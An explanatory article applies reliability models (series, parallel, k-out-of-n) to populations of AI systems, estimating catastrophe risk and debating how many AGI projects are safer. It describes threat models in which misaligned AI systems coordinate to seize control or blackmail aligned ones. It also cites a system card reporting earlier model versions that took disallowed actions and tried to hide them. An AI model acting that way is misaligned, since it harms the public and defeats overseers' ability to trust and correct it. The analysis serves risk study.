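# Series, parallel and k-out-of-n reliability models applied to populations of AI systems

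## The formulas: series, parallel and k-out-of-n systems

Reliability engineering estimates how likely a machine or other system made of parts is to do its job for a given length of time. Its simplest models need to know how likely each part is to fail and which combinations of failed parts make the system fail. A series system fails when any one part fails, and a parallel system fails only when every part has failed. Both are special cases of the k-out-of-n system, which fails once k of its n parts have failed.

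Engineers developed these models for missiles, aircraft and relay circuits, but the same arithmetic applies when the parts are AI systems. Suppose the world contains n AI systems, each with some chance of turning harmful within a year. Whether a hundred of them are more dangerous than one, and by how much, depends on how many would have to turn harmful to cause a catastrophe and whether they tend to turn harmful together. The standard formulas account for the number of failures required. In their simplest form, they assume that the parts fail independently.

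### Components and structure functions

A *component* is any part that the analyst treats as a single unit with two possible states, working or failed. The textbook chapter *Reliability* (McGraw-Hill, 2021) treats a car's engine as one component and its transmission as another, though each contains many parts. The variable $x_i$ is 1 if component $i$ works throughout a stated period and 0 if it fails during that period. A component's *failure probability* $q$ is the chance that $x_i = 0$, and its *reliability* $p = 1 - q$ is the chance that $x_i = 1$.

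The *structure function* $\phi$ takes the states of all the components and returns the state of the system, again 1 for working and 0 for failed. A car needs both its engine and its transmission, so for that pair $\phi = x_1 x_2$, which equals 1 only if both are 1. If the car can stop on either its front or its rear brakes, then for the brakes $\phi = 1 - (1 - x_1)(1 - x_2)$, which equals 0 only if both sets have failed. A car with half its brakes stops less well, as a footnote in the chapter notes, and the analyst decides whether it still counts as working. A large truck with eight tyres may be able to run on any four of them, in which case $\phi = 1$ if the $x_i$ add up to at least 4.

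A structure function lists which combinations of component failures cause the system to fail. It contains no probabilities, and someone has to settle the list before any calculation starts. Engineers normally also require the system to be coherent. In *System Structure and the Existence of a System Life*, Esary and Marshall (1963) call a system coherent if improving its components never impairs its performance.

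### Independence

Calculating a probability from a system's structure also requires an assumption about how failures are related. The formulas here assume that components are *independent*, meaning that learning that some of them failed does not change the probability that the others fail. The probability that several independent components all fail is the product of their individual probabilities of failing, and the probability that they all work is the product of their individual probabilities of working.

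In the lecture slides *System of Independent Components*, Rausand explains independence as one component's failure having no influence on the rest, and warns that this assumption is not always realistic. The McGraw-Hill chapter describes a case where it fails because heat from one component warms another and changes its chance of failing. But a lack of influence is not enough for independence. Two aircraft engines may have no effect on each other and still both stop because the same bad fuel is in both tanks, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If one engine stops, the other is then more likely to stop too, so the engines are not independent, and multiplying their failure probabilities underestimates the chance of losing both.

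### The three formulas

A series system works only if all $n$ components work. If each works with probability $1 - q$ and they are independent, all of them work with probability $(1 - q)^n$. So

$$P(\text{series system fails}) = 1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

If the components differ, the product $(1 - q_1)(1 - q_2)\cdots(1 - q_n)$ replaces the power. If an engine works with probability 0.95 and a transmission works with probability 0.99, the pair works with probability 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. This is slightly lower than the engine's probability alone, so the saying that a chain is as strong as its weakest link slightly overstates the reliability of a series system.

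This product rule is called Lusser's law. Høyland and Rausand (1994) write in *A brief history of reliability* that the first ten German V-1 missiles of the Second World War reportedly all failed, despite attempts to provide high-quality parts. They credit Robert Lusser, who was assigned to analyse the missile, with finding that its reliability was the product of the reliabilities of its parts. It is unclear who deserves the credit, because the US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) bases the V-1 model on Eric Pieruschka's theory that if one element survives with probability $1/x$, then $n$ identical elements survive with probability $(1/x)^n$. The rule soon reached American missile engineers. Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, used it to explain why complex missiles kept failing. A missile with 50 components in series, each 99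 percent reliable, works 60 percent of the time, and one with 300 such components works 5 percent of the time.

A parallel system fails only if all $n$ components fail, so under independence

$$P(\text{parallel system fails}) = q^n.$$

Carhart also gives the example of a guidance system that fails one time in four. If two are installed so that one takes over when the other fails, both fail with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, and reliability rises from 75 to 94 percent. Carhart saw the method's main advantage as not needing better components, though it does need a reliable device to switch between the two systems.

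For everything in between, one has to count patterns. Pick out $i$ particular components. The chance that exactly those fail and the other $n - i$ work is $q^i(1 - q)^{n-i}$. There are $\binom{n}{i} = \frac{n!}{i!(n-i)!}$ ways to choose which $i$ components fail, so the chance of exactly $i$ failures is $\binom{n}{i} q^i (1-q)^{n-i}$. A system that goes down at $k$ failures also goes down at $k + 1$, and so on up to $n$. No two of these cases can happen at once, so their chances add:

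$$P(\text{at least } k \text{ of } n \text{ fail}) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} q^i (1 - q)^{n-i}.$$

The series and parallel formulas are special cases of this sum. At $k = n$, the sum has a single term, $q^n$, which is the parallel formula. At $k = 1$, it includes every term except the one for zero failures, $(1 - q)^n$. Since the terms from 0 to $n$ add up to 1, the rest add up to $1 - (1 - q)^n$, which is the series formula. Unlike the series and parallel products, the sum requires the same $q$ for every component. If the probabilities differ, patterns with the same number of failures can have different probabilities, and the analyst has to add them up separately or use a more efficient algorithm.

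### An example by hand

Suppose three independent components each work with probability 0.9, so $q = 0.1$. The probability of no failures is 0.9³ = 0.729. Exactly one failure can happen in three ways, each with probability 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081, for a total of 0.243. Exactly two failures can also happen in three ways, each with probability 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.009, for a total of 0.027. All three fail with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. These four probabilities add up to 1, and a system's reliability is the sum of those for the outcomes in which it works.

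| Failures that bring the system down | Structure | Chance that the system fails | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | series | 0.271 | 0.729 |
| 2 or more | in between | 0.028 | 0.972 |
| all 3 | parallel | 0.001 | 0.999 |

*Binomial Distribution And The “k-out-of-n” Case*, a short NASA guide by Adams, gives the numbers in the last column as the chances that at least 3, 2 or 1 of the components work. The components are equally reliable in every row, so the 271-fold difference in the chance of failure comes entirely from the structure.

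The system in the middle row, which has three components and fails when two of them fail, can be less reliable than a single component. Its failure probability is $3q^2 - 2q^3$, which is 0.028 at $q = 0.1$ but 0.648 at $q = 0.6$. Birnbaum, Esary and Saunders (1961) proved that a broad class of systems has a critical level of component reliability, above which the system is more reliable than a single component and below which it is less reliable. Their paper generalised Moore and Shannon's *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays* (1956), which gave ways to make highly reliable circuits out of poor relays (electrically operated switches). Some of those methods went back to von Neumann's 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics*. The modern theory of structure functions came out of this line of work, and Esary and Marshall refer their readers to the 1961 paper for the definitions.

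### What "k-out-of-n" counts

The phrase "k-out-of-n system" has two opposite meanings. Many engineers count working components. Huseby and Dahl, in *STK3405*, a University of Oslo course, define it as a system that functions if and only if at least k components function. *Cumulative Information Generating Function and Generalized Gini Functions* (2023) uses the same definition, citing Boland and Proschan. *Graph reliability evaluation via random K-out-of-N systems* (2021), citing Barlow and Proschan, instead counts failed components, so the system stops working once at least K of them have failed.

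Careful writers add a letter to "k-out-of-n" to show whether k counts working parts (G, for "good") or failures (F). Akiba, Nakamura and colleagues explain the letters for systems in which the k parts must be neighbours, but the two cases below are the same for ordinary systems. A 1-out-of-n:F system is a series system, since one failure is fatal. A 1-out-of-n:G system is a parallel system, since one working part is enough.

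A system that needs k of its n parts to work fails once n − k + 1 parts have failed, so a k-out-of-n:G system is also an (n − k + 1)-out-of-n:F system. The truck that needs four of its eight tyres is 4-out-of-8:G and 5-out-of-8:F. Huseby and Dahl, who count working parts, draw a 2-out-of-4 system, which fails when three of its four components fail. The popular 2-out-of-3 system is the same under both conventions, so it doesn't show which one a writer is using. For other systems, confusing the conventions can cause large errors. With the three components above, "1-out-of-3" means a failure chance of 0.001 if k counts working parts and 0.271 if it counts failures.

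The danger from AI systems lies in their failures, so from here on k counts failures, and "k-out-of-n" without a letter means k-out-of-n:F.

### From machines to AI systems

When these models are applied to AI, each component is an AI system, which fails when it turns harmful, and failure of the whole structure is catastrophe. The failure probability $q$ is the chance that one AI system turns harmful within a stated period, and the *catastrophe threshold* $k$ is the smallest number of harmful AI systems that causes catastrophe. In a series structure ($k = 1$, or *weakest-link*), one harmful system is enough. In a parallel structure ($k = n$, or *best-shot*), catastrophe occurs only if all $n$ systems turn harmful, so one safe system prevents it.

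Here, an AI system counts as "working" if it does no harm. A system that crashes and produces nothing is therefore working, even though it has failed its owner. Adams notes that one party's success can be another party's failure, so the analyst has to define "working" first.

The analyst also has to choose the unit. "One AI system" could mean a trained model, a single running copy of it, or everything that one developer has in service, and n differs enormously between these. The formulas can also apply at two levels. In an example from Adams, a spacecraft has four gyros and needs at least two of them to work. Each gyro has two sensors and needs one of them. If each sensor works with probability 0.5255, each gyro works with probability about 0.775, and using that number in the formula for the gyros gives 0.962 for the whole set. A developer's fleet could likewise be treated as a component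 made up of running copies, but this would require the strong assumption that copies of one model fail independently.

Engineers have begun to apply structure functions to AI. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three language models read the same web pages on chemical hazards and took a majority vote on which official hazard codes applied. A component fails here when it answers one request wrongly, which is far milder than turning harmful, and $q$ is the probability of failure per request. They treat the vote as lost when at least two of the three models fail, which is the 2-out-of-3 structure. They also point out that this is too pessimistic, because two failures spoil the vote only if they are the same mistake. If one model leaves out one code and another leaves out a different code, each code still gets two votes and the answer is correct.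 A count of failures doesn't include this detail, and the same could be true of harmful AI systems. Several of them doing unrelated damage may not do as much harm as the same number could by working toward the same end. If they got in each other's way, even coherence would fail, because one more harmful system could then make catastrophe less likely.

Finally, an estimate of $q$ is meaningful only for a specified period, and two estimates are comparable only if they cover the same length of time. Adams considers a vehicle that has a 1-in-400 chance of failing on each mission and is restored to its original condition before every flight. Its chance of completing 100 missions without failing is 0.779, so its chance of failing at some point is about 22 percent. This is the series formula with missions in place of components. By the same formula, an AI system with a constant 1 percent chance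 of turning harmful each year has a 9.6 percent chance of doing so within ten years.

The period matters in another way when k is more than 1. As Esary and Marshall showed, the standard calculation assumes that a failed component stays failed. But an AI system might turn harmful in March and be back under control by June, before a second one turns harmful in September. If catastrophe requires two harmful systems at the same time, it doesn't occur that year, even though two systems failed during the year. When systems can be repaired like this, the binomial sum gives an upper limit on the risk.

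## What happens to the risk as independent AI systems are added

Suppose n independent AI systems each have the same chance q of turning harmful within a year, and developers add more of them. The effect on the probability of catastrophe depends on whether k, the number of harmful systems needed to cause one, stays fixed or rises with n. Which rule fits AI depends on how a catastrophe would come about, and the arithmetic doesn't determine that. The values of q in the tables below are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real one.

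### When the threshold stays fixed

In a series structure, one harmful system is enough however many systems there are. With q = 0.01, the risk grows as follows.

| AI systems (n) | Average number that turn harmful | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99.996% |

At first the risk is almost proportional to n, so ten systems carry nearly ten times the risk of one. Growth slows once two or more failures in the same year become likely, because one failure is enough to cause the catastrophe. The risk reaches 50 percent at 69 systems. With 100 systems there is an average of one failure a year, but about 37 percent of years pass with none.

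Now suppose that catastrophe takes three harmful systems, again with q = 0.01.

| AI systems (n) | Chance that at least 3 turn harmful |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0001% (one in a million) |
| 10 | 0.011% |
| 100 | 7.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% |

The higher threshold reduces the risk less as the population grows. Compared with the series structure, it cuts the risk by a factor of about 840 at n = 10 and 8 at n = 100, and at n = 1,000 the two risks are almost the same. While failures are rare, the risk depends mainly on how many trios of systems could fail together. There is one trio among 3 systems and there are 120 among 10, and the risk rises 114-fold between those rows. Doubling a population that is small but larger than a handful therefore multiplies the risk by roughly eight, whereas in a series structure the risk would only double.

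The same thing happens at any fixed k. As n grows, the average number of failures, nq, eventually passes k, and the risk then approaches certainty. With k = 3 and q = 0.01, the average reaches k at 300 systems. With ten systems the risk is about 1 in 9,000 a year, and an observer might reasonably think the arrangement safe. With 100 systems the risk is 700 times higher, although no individual system has become more likely to fail.

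### When the threshold rises with the population

A parallel structure fails only if every system fails, so each new system raises k, the number of failures required, by one. If each system fails independently with probability q = 0.1, each new system cuts the risk tenfold.

| AI systems (n) | Chance that all turn harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 |

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, do the calculation in the last row for safety techniques instead of AI systems. If ten techniques each fail one time in ten, and all must fail before harm results, the chance of failure is one in ten billion. A single technique that fails a tenth as often as any of them still has a one in a hundred chance of failure. They then warn that safety techniques may share weaknesses, in which case the one-in-ten-billion figure no longer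 holds.

The threshold can also rise more slowly than the number of systems. Suppose catastrophe occurs when a majority of the systems turn harmful, with n odd to avoid ties.

| AI systems (n) | Failures needed (k) | Risk if q = 0.1 | Risk if q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.028 | 0.648 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.0086 | 0.683 |
| 11 | 6 | 0.0003 | 0.753 |

Under this rule, more systems make the world safer if q is 0.1 and more dangerous if q is 0.6. The arithmetic is the same as in Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, with a harmful AI system in place of a juror who votes wrongly. Condorcet assumed that each juror is right more often than not and votes independently. He concluded that larger groups are more reliable and that very large ones are almost infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls both conclusions controversial. Other jury theorems,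 with different premises, imply that a limited, possibly small, group is best.

### What one more system changes

A short proof explains all of these tables. It uses pivotal decomposition, a method Huseby and Dahl teach. The analyst picks one component, calculates the whole system's reliability once assuming that component works and once assuming it has failed, and then averages the two results, weighted by the probability of each case. Here the chosen component is the newly added AI system. Let $R(n, k)$ be the chance that at least $k$ of $n$ AI systems fail.

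Suppose first that $k$ stays the same when the newcomer arrives. If the newcomer fails, which has probability $q$, then only $k - 1$ of the original $n$ systems need to fail. If it doesn't, $k$ of them still do. So

$$R(n+1, k) = q\,R(n, k-1) + (1-q)\,R(n, k).$$

Subtracting $R(n, k)$ from both sides leaves $q$ times the difference between $R(n, k-1)$ and $R(n, k)$. "At least $k - 1$" and "at least $k$" differ only in the case of exactly $k - 1$, which gives

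$$R(n+1, k) - R(n, k) = q \cdot P(\text{exactly } k-1 \text{ of } n \text{ fail}).$$

An added system changes the outcome only when the others are one failure short of the threshold and it fails too. *Nearly tight universal bounds for the binomial tail probabilities* (Zhu, Li and Hayashi, 2022) uses the same recursion, written for the chance of at most $k$ events, to prove that this chance always falls as $n$ grows.

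Now suppose that $k$ rises by one when the newcomer arrives. If the newcomer fails, $k$ of the original systems must also fail to reach the new threshold of $k + 1$. If it doesn't, $k + 1$ of them must. So

$$R(n+1, k+1) = q\,R(n, k) + (1-q)\,R(n, k+1),$$

and subtracting this from $R(n, k)$ gives

$$R(n, k) - R(n+1, k+1) = (1-q) \cdot P(\text{exactly } k \text{ of } n \text{ fail}).$$

In this case, the added system prevents a catastrophe when just enough of the others fail to reach the old threshold and the added system does not fail. Both right-hand sides are positive for any q between 0 and 1. Whether the risk rises or falls therefore depends only on whether the added system raises the threshold, and q affects only the size of the change.

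One of Adams's examples has a threshold that rises in this way. A military planner has eight helicopters, each of which works with probability 0.8, and needs six for a rescue. The mission fails if at least three break down, so its chance of success is 0.797. If the planner adds a ninth helicopter and still needs six, the mission fails only if at least four break down. The ninth helicopter saves the mission when it works and exactly three of the original eight break down. The chance of exactly three breakdowns among the eight is 0.147, so the risk falls by 0.8 × 0.147, or about 0.117, and the chance of success rises to 0.914.

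Under majority rule the two effects alternate, which is why that table skips the even numbers. With q = 0.1, the chance that more than half of the systems fail is 0.1 for one system, 0.01 for two, 0.028 for three, 0.0037 for four and 0.0086 for five. The risk drops when the second system raises k from 1 to 2, then rises when a third is added because k stays at 2, though it remains lower than with one system.

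Adding two systems at a time removes the zigzag. If n is odd and k is a bare majority, two more systems raise k by one. They cause a catastrophe if exactly k − 1 of the others fail and both newcomers do too, and they prevent one if exactly k of the others fail and both newcomers stay sound. The net change in risk works out as

$$\binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^k (2q - 1),$$

which is negative when q is below one half and positive when q is above it. For n = 1 and q = 0.6 it comes to 0.24 × 0.2 = 0.048, the step from 0.6 to 0.648 in the table.

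The identities also show how the effect of adding a system depends on whether the threshold k rises by one, which lowers the risk, or stays the same, which increases it. The ratio of the fall in risk to the rise is $(n - k + 1)/k$, which doesn't depend on q. For example, with 100 systems, k = 3 and q = 0.01, the risk is 7.9 percent. Adding one system increases it to 8.1 percent if k stays at 3 and lowers it to 1.9 percent if k becomes 4, so the fall is about 33 times the rise. If it isn't known in advance whether an added system will raise k, adding it lowers the risk on average as long as the probability that it does is more than $k/(n + 1)$. In this example, that is 3 in 101, or about 3 percent. For a parallel structure, where k = n, it is $n/(n+1)$, which is close to 1 when n is large, because an addition that leaves k unchanged increases the risk n times as much as one that raises k lowers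 it.

### A threshold at a fixed share of the population

Majority rule is one case of a threshold set at a fixed share $f$ of the population, so that $k = fn$. In the next table, the threshold is 20 percent.

| AI systems (n) | Failures needed (k) | Risk if q = 0.1 | Risk if q = 0.2 | Risk if q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 26% | 62% | 85% |
| 100 | 20 | 0.20% | 54% | 99.1% |
| 1,000 | 200 | about 3 in 10²¹ | 51% | over 99.99% |

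This follows from the law of large numbers. The share of systems that fail averages q, and its standard deviation, a measure of its typical distance from that average, is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$. With q = 0.1, the standard deviation is 9.5 percentage points for ten systems, so a share of 20 percent is not unusual. For 1,000 systems it is just under 1 point, and 20 percent is more than ten standard deviations above the average. As n grows, the risk approaches zero if q is below f, one if q is above f, and one half if they are equal.

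Rossignol's *Arbitrary threshold widths for monotone symmetric properties* measures how abrupt this switch is by the range of component failure probabilities over which the system goes from almost surely working to almost surely failing. For a k-out-of-n system, its variance argument gives a range centred on k/n with a width of the order of $\sqrt{f(1-f)/n}$. With f = 0.2, that is about 4 percentage points for 100 systems and 0.04 points for a million. For a million systems, an estimate of q to the nearest percentage point would therefore be useless if q were close to the threshold, though even a crude estimate would do if q were far from it.

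When q is below f, the risk falls exponentially as systems are added. The standard upper limit, which *Tight Sample Bounds for Renyi and Min-Entropy Estimation* (2026) states in this form, is

$$P(\text{at least } fn \text{ of } n \text{ fail}) \le e^{-nD}, \qquad D = f \ln\frac{f}{q} + (1-f)\ln\frac{1-f}{1-q}.$$

D is the relative entropy between f and q. It is zero when they are equal and grows as they move apart. *A Toolbox for Refined Information-Theoretic Analyses with Applications* (2024) gives a matching lower limit, so D is the true long-run rate, although the upper limit can be well above the actual risk. With f = 0.2 and q = 0.1, D is 0.044, and the formula gives 1.2 percent for 100 systems, compared with 0.20 percent in the table. Zhu and colleagues point out that no constant factor can correct for this difference, because the ratio between the two values keeps growing with n.

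At f = 1, D becomes ln(1/q) and the limit becomes $q^n$, the parallel formula. At f = 1/2, each added system multiplies the limit by $2\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. This factor is 0.6 if q = 0.1, so adding a few systems lowers the limit substantially. If q = 0.4, the factor is 0.98, and it takes about 34 more systems to halve the limit. A large population that fails only if a majority of its systems fail is therefore very safe when each system is fairly reliable, but when q is only a little under one half, the risk falls slowly as systems are added.

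### Repeated exposure over time

Years combine in series, like the missions of Adams's vehicle, however the AI systems are connected within each year. If each year has an independent chance R of catastrophe, the chance over m years is $1 - (1 - R)^m$.

This applies even to a parallel structure. Three systems with q = 0.1 all fail in a given year with probability 0.001, so the probability that this happens at least once is 1 percent over ten years and 9.5 percent over a hundred. These figures assume that any system that fails is repaired before the next year starts. If a system that turns harmful stays harmful, each has a 65 percent chance of failing within ten years, and the chance that all three do is 28 percent, almost 28 times the risk with annual repair.

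Without repair, the effect of adding systems under majority rule can also reverse over time. A system with a 10 percent chance of turning harmful each year has a 52 percent chance of turning harmful within seven years, so adding systems lowers the risk over one year but raises it over seven.

When every system can cause a catastrophe alone, systems and periods are interchangeable, so 100 systems running for one year carry the same risk as one system running for 100 years. This matters for limits that regulators might set per company and per month. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of requiring AI companies to incur less than 1 percent existential risk per month (roughly, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats the danger as a hazard rate, the chance of a catastrophe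 each month given that none has happened yet, and calculates that a rate of 0.01 adds up to about 11 percent over a year. If five companies each ran at the 1 percent limit, and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one caused a catastrophe within the year would be $1 - 0.99^{60}$, or 45 percent.

The monthly risks don't have to be equal. Gan adds up the hazard over the whole period to get a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$. In a worked example from the AI Futures Project, which published the proposal by Lifland and colleagues, that probability is 75 percent over 18 months. The period runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This corresponds to H = 1.39, or an average of 0.077 a month, which is nearly eight times the example limit.

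### How small q has to be

Given an acceptable total risk, we can also solve the formulas for the q that each system must meet. In a series structure with a target of 1 percent, $(1-q)^n = 0.99$, so $q = 1 - 0.99^{1/n}$, which is very close to the target divided by n. In a parallel structure with the same target, $q = 0.01^{1/n}$. The other rules need a numerical solution.

| Catastrophe requires | Largest q for 1% total risk, n = 100 | Largest q for 1% total risk, n = 1,000,000 |
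|---|---|---|
| 1 failure (series) | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 0.000001% (1 in 100 million) |
| 3 failures | 0.44% | 0.000044% (1 in 2.3 million) |
| more than half | about 39% | 49.9% |
| all (parallel) | 95.5% | 99.9995% |

The last two rows allow such a high q only because the systems are assumed to be independent. In the first row, the requirement gets stricter with each added system and each added period. Keeping the risk from a million systems to 1 percent over ten years requires a q of one in a billion per year.

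Testing can't easily confirm numbers that small. Suppose the unit is one interaction with an AI system, and a developer runs N test interactions without a failure. If each interaction fails with probability q, the chance of that result is $(1-q)^N$, which drops to 5 percent when N is about 3/q. To rule out a q above 1 in 100 million with 95 percent confidence, the developer would need about 300 million tests without a failure, all representative of real use.

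Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic address this problem in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They note that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. Their formula for the chance that at least one of n queries produces a dangerous output is the series formula, with a separate probability for each query. To estimate those probabilities without waiting for a failure, they measure how likely each query is to produce the behaviour, even when that is rare, and then extrapolate from the worst queries in a small set to the worst in a much larger one. When they used 900 queries to forecast misuse across 90,000, their estimate for the single riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. That accuracy is useful for finding problems before release, but a tenfold error can mean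 the difference between a total risk of 1 percent and one of nearly 10 percent.

Some measured rates of milder misbehaviour are far above the strictest requirement, which is 1 in 100 million per interaction. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that, in fewer than 0.001 percent of interactions during internal testing, earlier versions of the model took actions they appeared to recognise as disallowed and then tried to hide them. At a rate of exactly 0.001 percent, a million interactions would contain ten such cases on average. None of these cases was close to a catastrophe, and the rate of catastrophic acts could be much lower, but it would have to be at least a thousand times lower than 0.001 percent to meet the requirement.

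Aviation regulators have also had to divide a small total risk among many possible causes. According to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, the British authority that certified Concorde wanted the combined probability of all catastrophic failure conditions to be at most 1 in 10 million per flight hour. It assumed there were no more than a hundred such conditions and allowed each a probability of 1 in a billion. It also required a design in which no single failure could cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure was.

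## Which structure an AI catastrophe would have

Applying any of these formulas requires first deciding what counts as one AI system, what counts as its failure, and how many failures cause a catastrophe. Several disputes about whether more AI systems would make the world safer arise because people make these choices differently.

### What counts as one system

Suppose a developer runs a million copies of one model, and the model has a 1 percent chance of turning harmful within a year. If the model is the unit, then n = 1 and the risk is 1 percent under any structure. If each copy is an independent unit with the same 1 percent chance, about 10,000 copies turn harmful that year on average. A series structure then makes catastrophe practically certain, while a parallel structure makes it practically impossible because all million copies would have to turn harmful.

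The number of components to count depends on where the harm comes from. Copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers that training produces, so a harmful goal acquired in training is present in all of them, and for that kind of failure they count as one component. If a copy turns harmful because of something that happens to it alone, such as a conversation with a manipulative user, the copies count as separate components, each with its own failure probability q, which is probably much smaller.

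Choosing a smaller q for the copies doesn't make the two counts equivalent. If each copy has a 1 in 100 million chance a year of turning harmful, the series risk is again 1 percent. But if a catastrophe takes 1,000 harmful copies, independent copies essentially never cause one, since on average only 0.01 copies turn harmful a year. With a fault in the shared weights, the risk is still 1 percent, because whenever the model is harmful, all million copies are.

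### What counts as failure

"Turning harmful" could mean attempting a catastrophe or succeeding at one. Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance of making an attempt each year, and safeguards stop 999 in 1,000 attempts. If only a successful attempt counts as a failure, q is 0.001 percent and the structure is series by definition, since one success is the catastrophe. This definition is simple, but q may then depend on the population, because other AI systems may be among the safeguards and adding sound ones would lower q for every system. Counting attempts as failures puts that effect in the structure instead, so it is better for analyzing what an added system does.

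Catastrophe also needs a definition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent loss of human influence over civilisation's course. These outcomes could have different thresholds. One system might be able to start a lethal pandemic, but extinction would also require that no scattered population survive. Humans could lose influence gradually, without any decisive incident, as institutions hand decisions to many systems.

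### Harm that one system can do alone

A catastrophe has a series structure if a single harmful system can do enough damage by itself, neither people nor other AI systems can stop it in time, and recovery is impossible. An engineered pandemic is a plausible example, because a pathogen keeps spreading after one release.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses this structure to model the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. If one developer's AGI is misaligned, meaning its goals conflict with human interests, it ruins every developer, including those that waited. The loss from catastrophe therefore appears identically in every developer's payoff and cancels out, so even a much larger disaster would not deter anyone from deploying early. That result depends on k = 1. If catastrophe required more than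 one failure, a developer that held back might keep the number of failures below the threshold, and the loss would no longer cancel.

The same structure supports an argument for having fewer AGI projects. A commenter on *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, which the research organisation Forethought published in 2024, compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn of aligned and misaligned systems. More projects mean more draws, and one bad draw could be catastrophic. Racing makes this worse by encouraging developers to cut corners, but the number of draws would matter even without a race.

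### Harm that needs many systems

Other catastrophes would have a k-out-of-n structure with a large k. They resemble a financial crisis, which comes from the combined behaviour of many banks, none of which could wreck the economy alone. Suppose AI systems run much of business and government, and many of them tend to seek more influence than people would knowingly give them. No single system could seize control, but people might not recover if enough systems turned against them at once.

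People disagree about whether the threshold would ever be crossed. Sceptics argue that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would police one another. They add that the world may already be unable to recover from simultaneous coups by every world leader, yet this doesn't make such coups likely. Their opponents reply that a system with enough influence might gain more from a catastrophe than from obeying the rules, especially if it expected people to take its influence back. They also point to China's warlord era in the early twentieth century, when many military commanders seized power without especially strong coordination.

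The main question is whether a group of systems that could cause a catastrophe, and benefit from it, could coordinate against the rest. One sceptic thought this would be difficult if each system had the power of a company and fairly easy if each had the power of a country. The more power each system has, the fewer are needed to cause a catastrophe, so k is smaller. The same sceptic was asked whether the threshold would eventually be crossed if alignment remained unsolved, and answered "probably", with a lot of uncertainty. Coordination would also break the assumption of independence, because a system that waits for allies is likely to defect when they do.

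### Harm that any one sound system could prevent

A parallel structure requires that a single sound system can detect every harmful one and stop them all in time, without the conflict itself becoming a catastrophe. The sound system must also stay sound while it acts as a guard.

One proposal that relies on something close to this accepts that any given AGI would probably be misaligned, and suggests building many different ones at once so that some turn out aligned. The aligned minority might prevail because they would all work toward the same goals, while the misaligned systems would pursue goals that differ from one another. If each system had an independent 10 percent chance of being aligned, building 22 would give a 90 percent chance that at least one was aligned.

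The proposal's supporters compare a single AGI that has a 10 percent chance of being aligned with groups of 10, 100 and 10,000 in which exactly a tenth are aligned. In a series structure, the single AGI is the best option, because every group contains a misaligned system and is doomed. In a parallel structure, all the groups are safe and the single AGI is the worst option. If a catastrophe requires 20 misaligned systems, the group of 10 is safe and the two larger groups are not.

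Critics object that the 10 percent reflects uncertainty about a single question, whether current methods produce aligned AI. If so, there is a 10 percent chance that all the systems are aligned and a 90 percent chance that none are, so a thousand systems are no safer than one. Others doubt that an aligned minority would help, because a war between AI systems could harm people whoever won, and could be worse for them than rule by one misaligned AI. Misaligned systems might also torture people to blackmail the aligned ones.

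The dispute over AGI projects includes a milder version of the parallel view. In the discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, one co-author answered the urn argument by saying that while one bad apple might spoil the bunch, one good apple might also save it. Here the component is a project, and it fails if it doesn't learn how to make its AI safe. A project that succeeded could share its solution, publish convincing evidence that standard training produces power-seeking AI, or show that safe methods are commercially viable, which would leave its rivals without an excuse. The commenter doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to competitors and expected the evidence to be unclear. The commenter also thought that the responses most likely to work, such as a government stopping the other projects, amounted to centralisation.

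The author guessed that the world would be better off with five projects, two of which had solved the problem, than with one project that had a 40 percent chance of solving it. The single project fails 60 percent of the time. Two successes in five leave three failures, so the guess is right only if three failures would cause a catastrophe less than 60 percent of the time. If the number of successes isn't known in advance, and each of the five projects independently has a 40 percent chance of success, the risk depends on k as follows.

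| Failed projects needed for catastrophe (k) | Risk with five projects | Risk with one project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (one bad apple spoils the bunch) | 99% | 60% |
| 2 | 91% | 60% |
| 3 | 68% | 60% |
| 4 | 34% | 60% |
| 5 (one good apple saves the bunch) | 8% | 60% |

Both sides could therefore agree on how likely each project is to fail and still reach opposite conclusions. The author thought the good-apple view was right by a large margin for existing AI and the next few years, but that this could easily reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons.

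The same projects can have a different structure for a different kind of failure. Another commenter on *Should there be just one western AGI project?* argued that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one. Suppose thieves have a 50 percent chance of stealing a single project's model. If there were three projects, and dividing their efforts cut the thieves' chance against each to 33 percent, they would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.67³, or 70 percent. The article had already argued that a single project would attract more serious attacks. Its best guess, which it called very uncertain, was that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Neither the series nor the parallel formula includes that danger.

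### How attack and defence set the threshold

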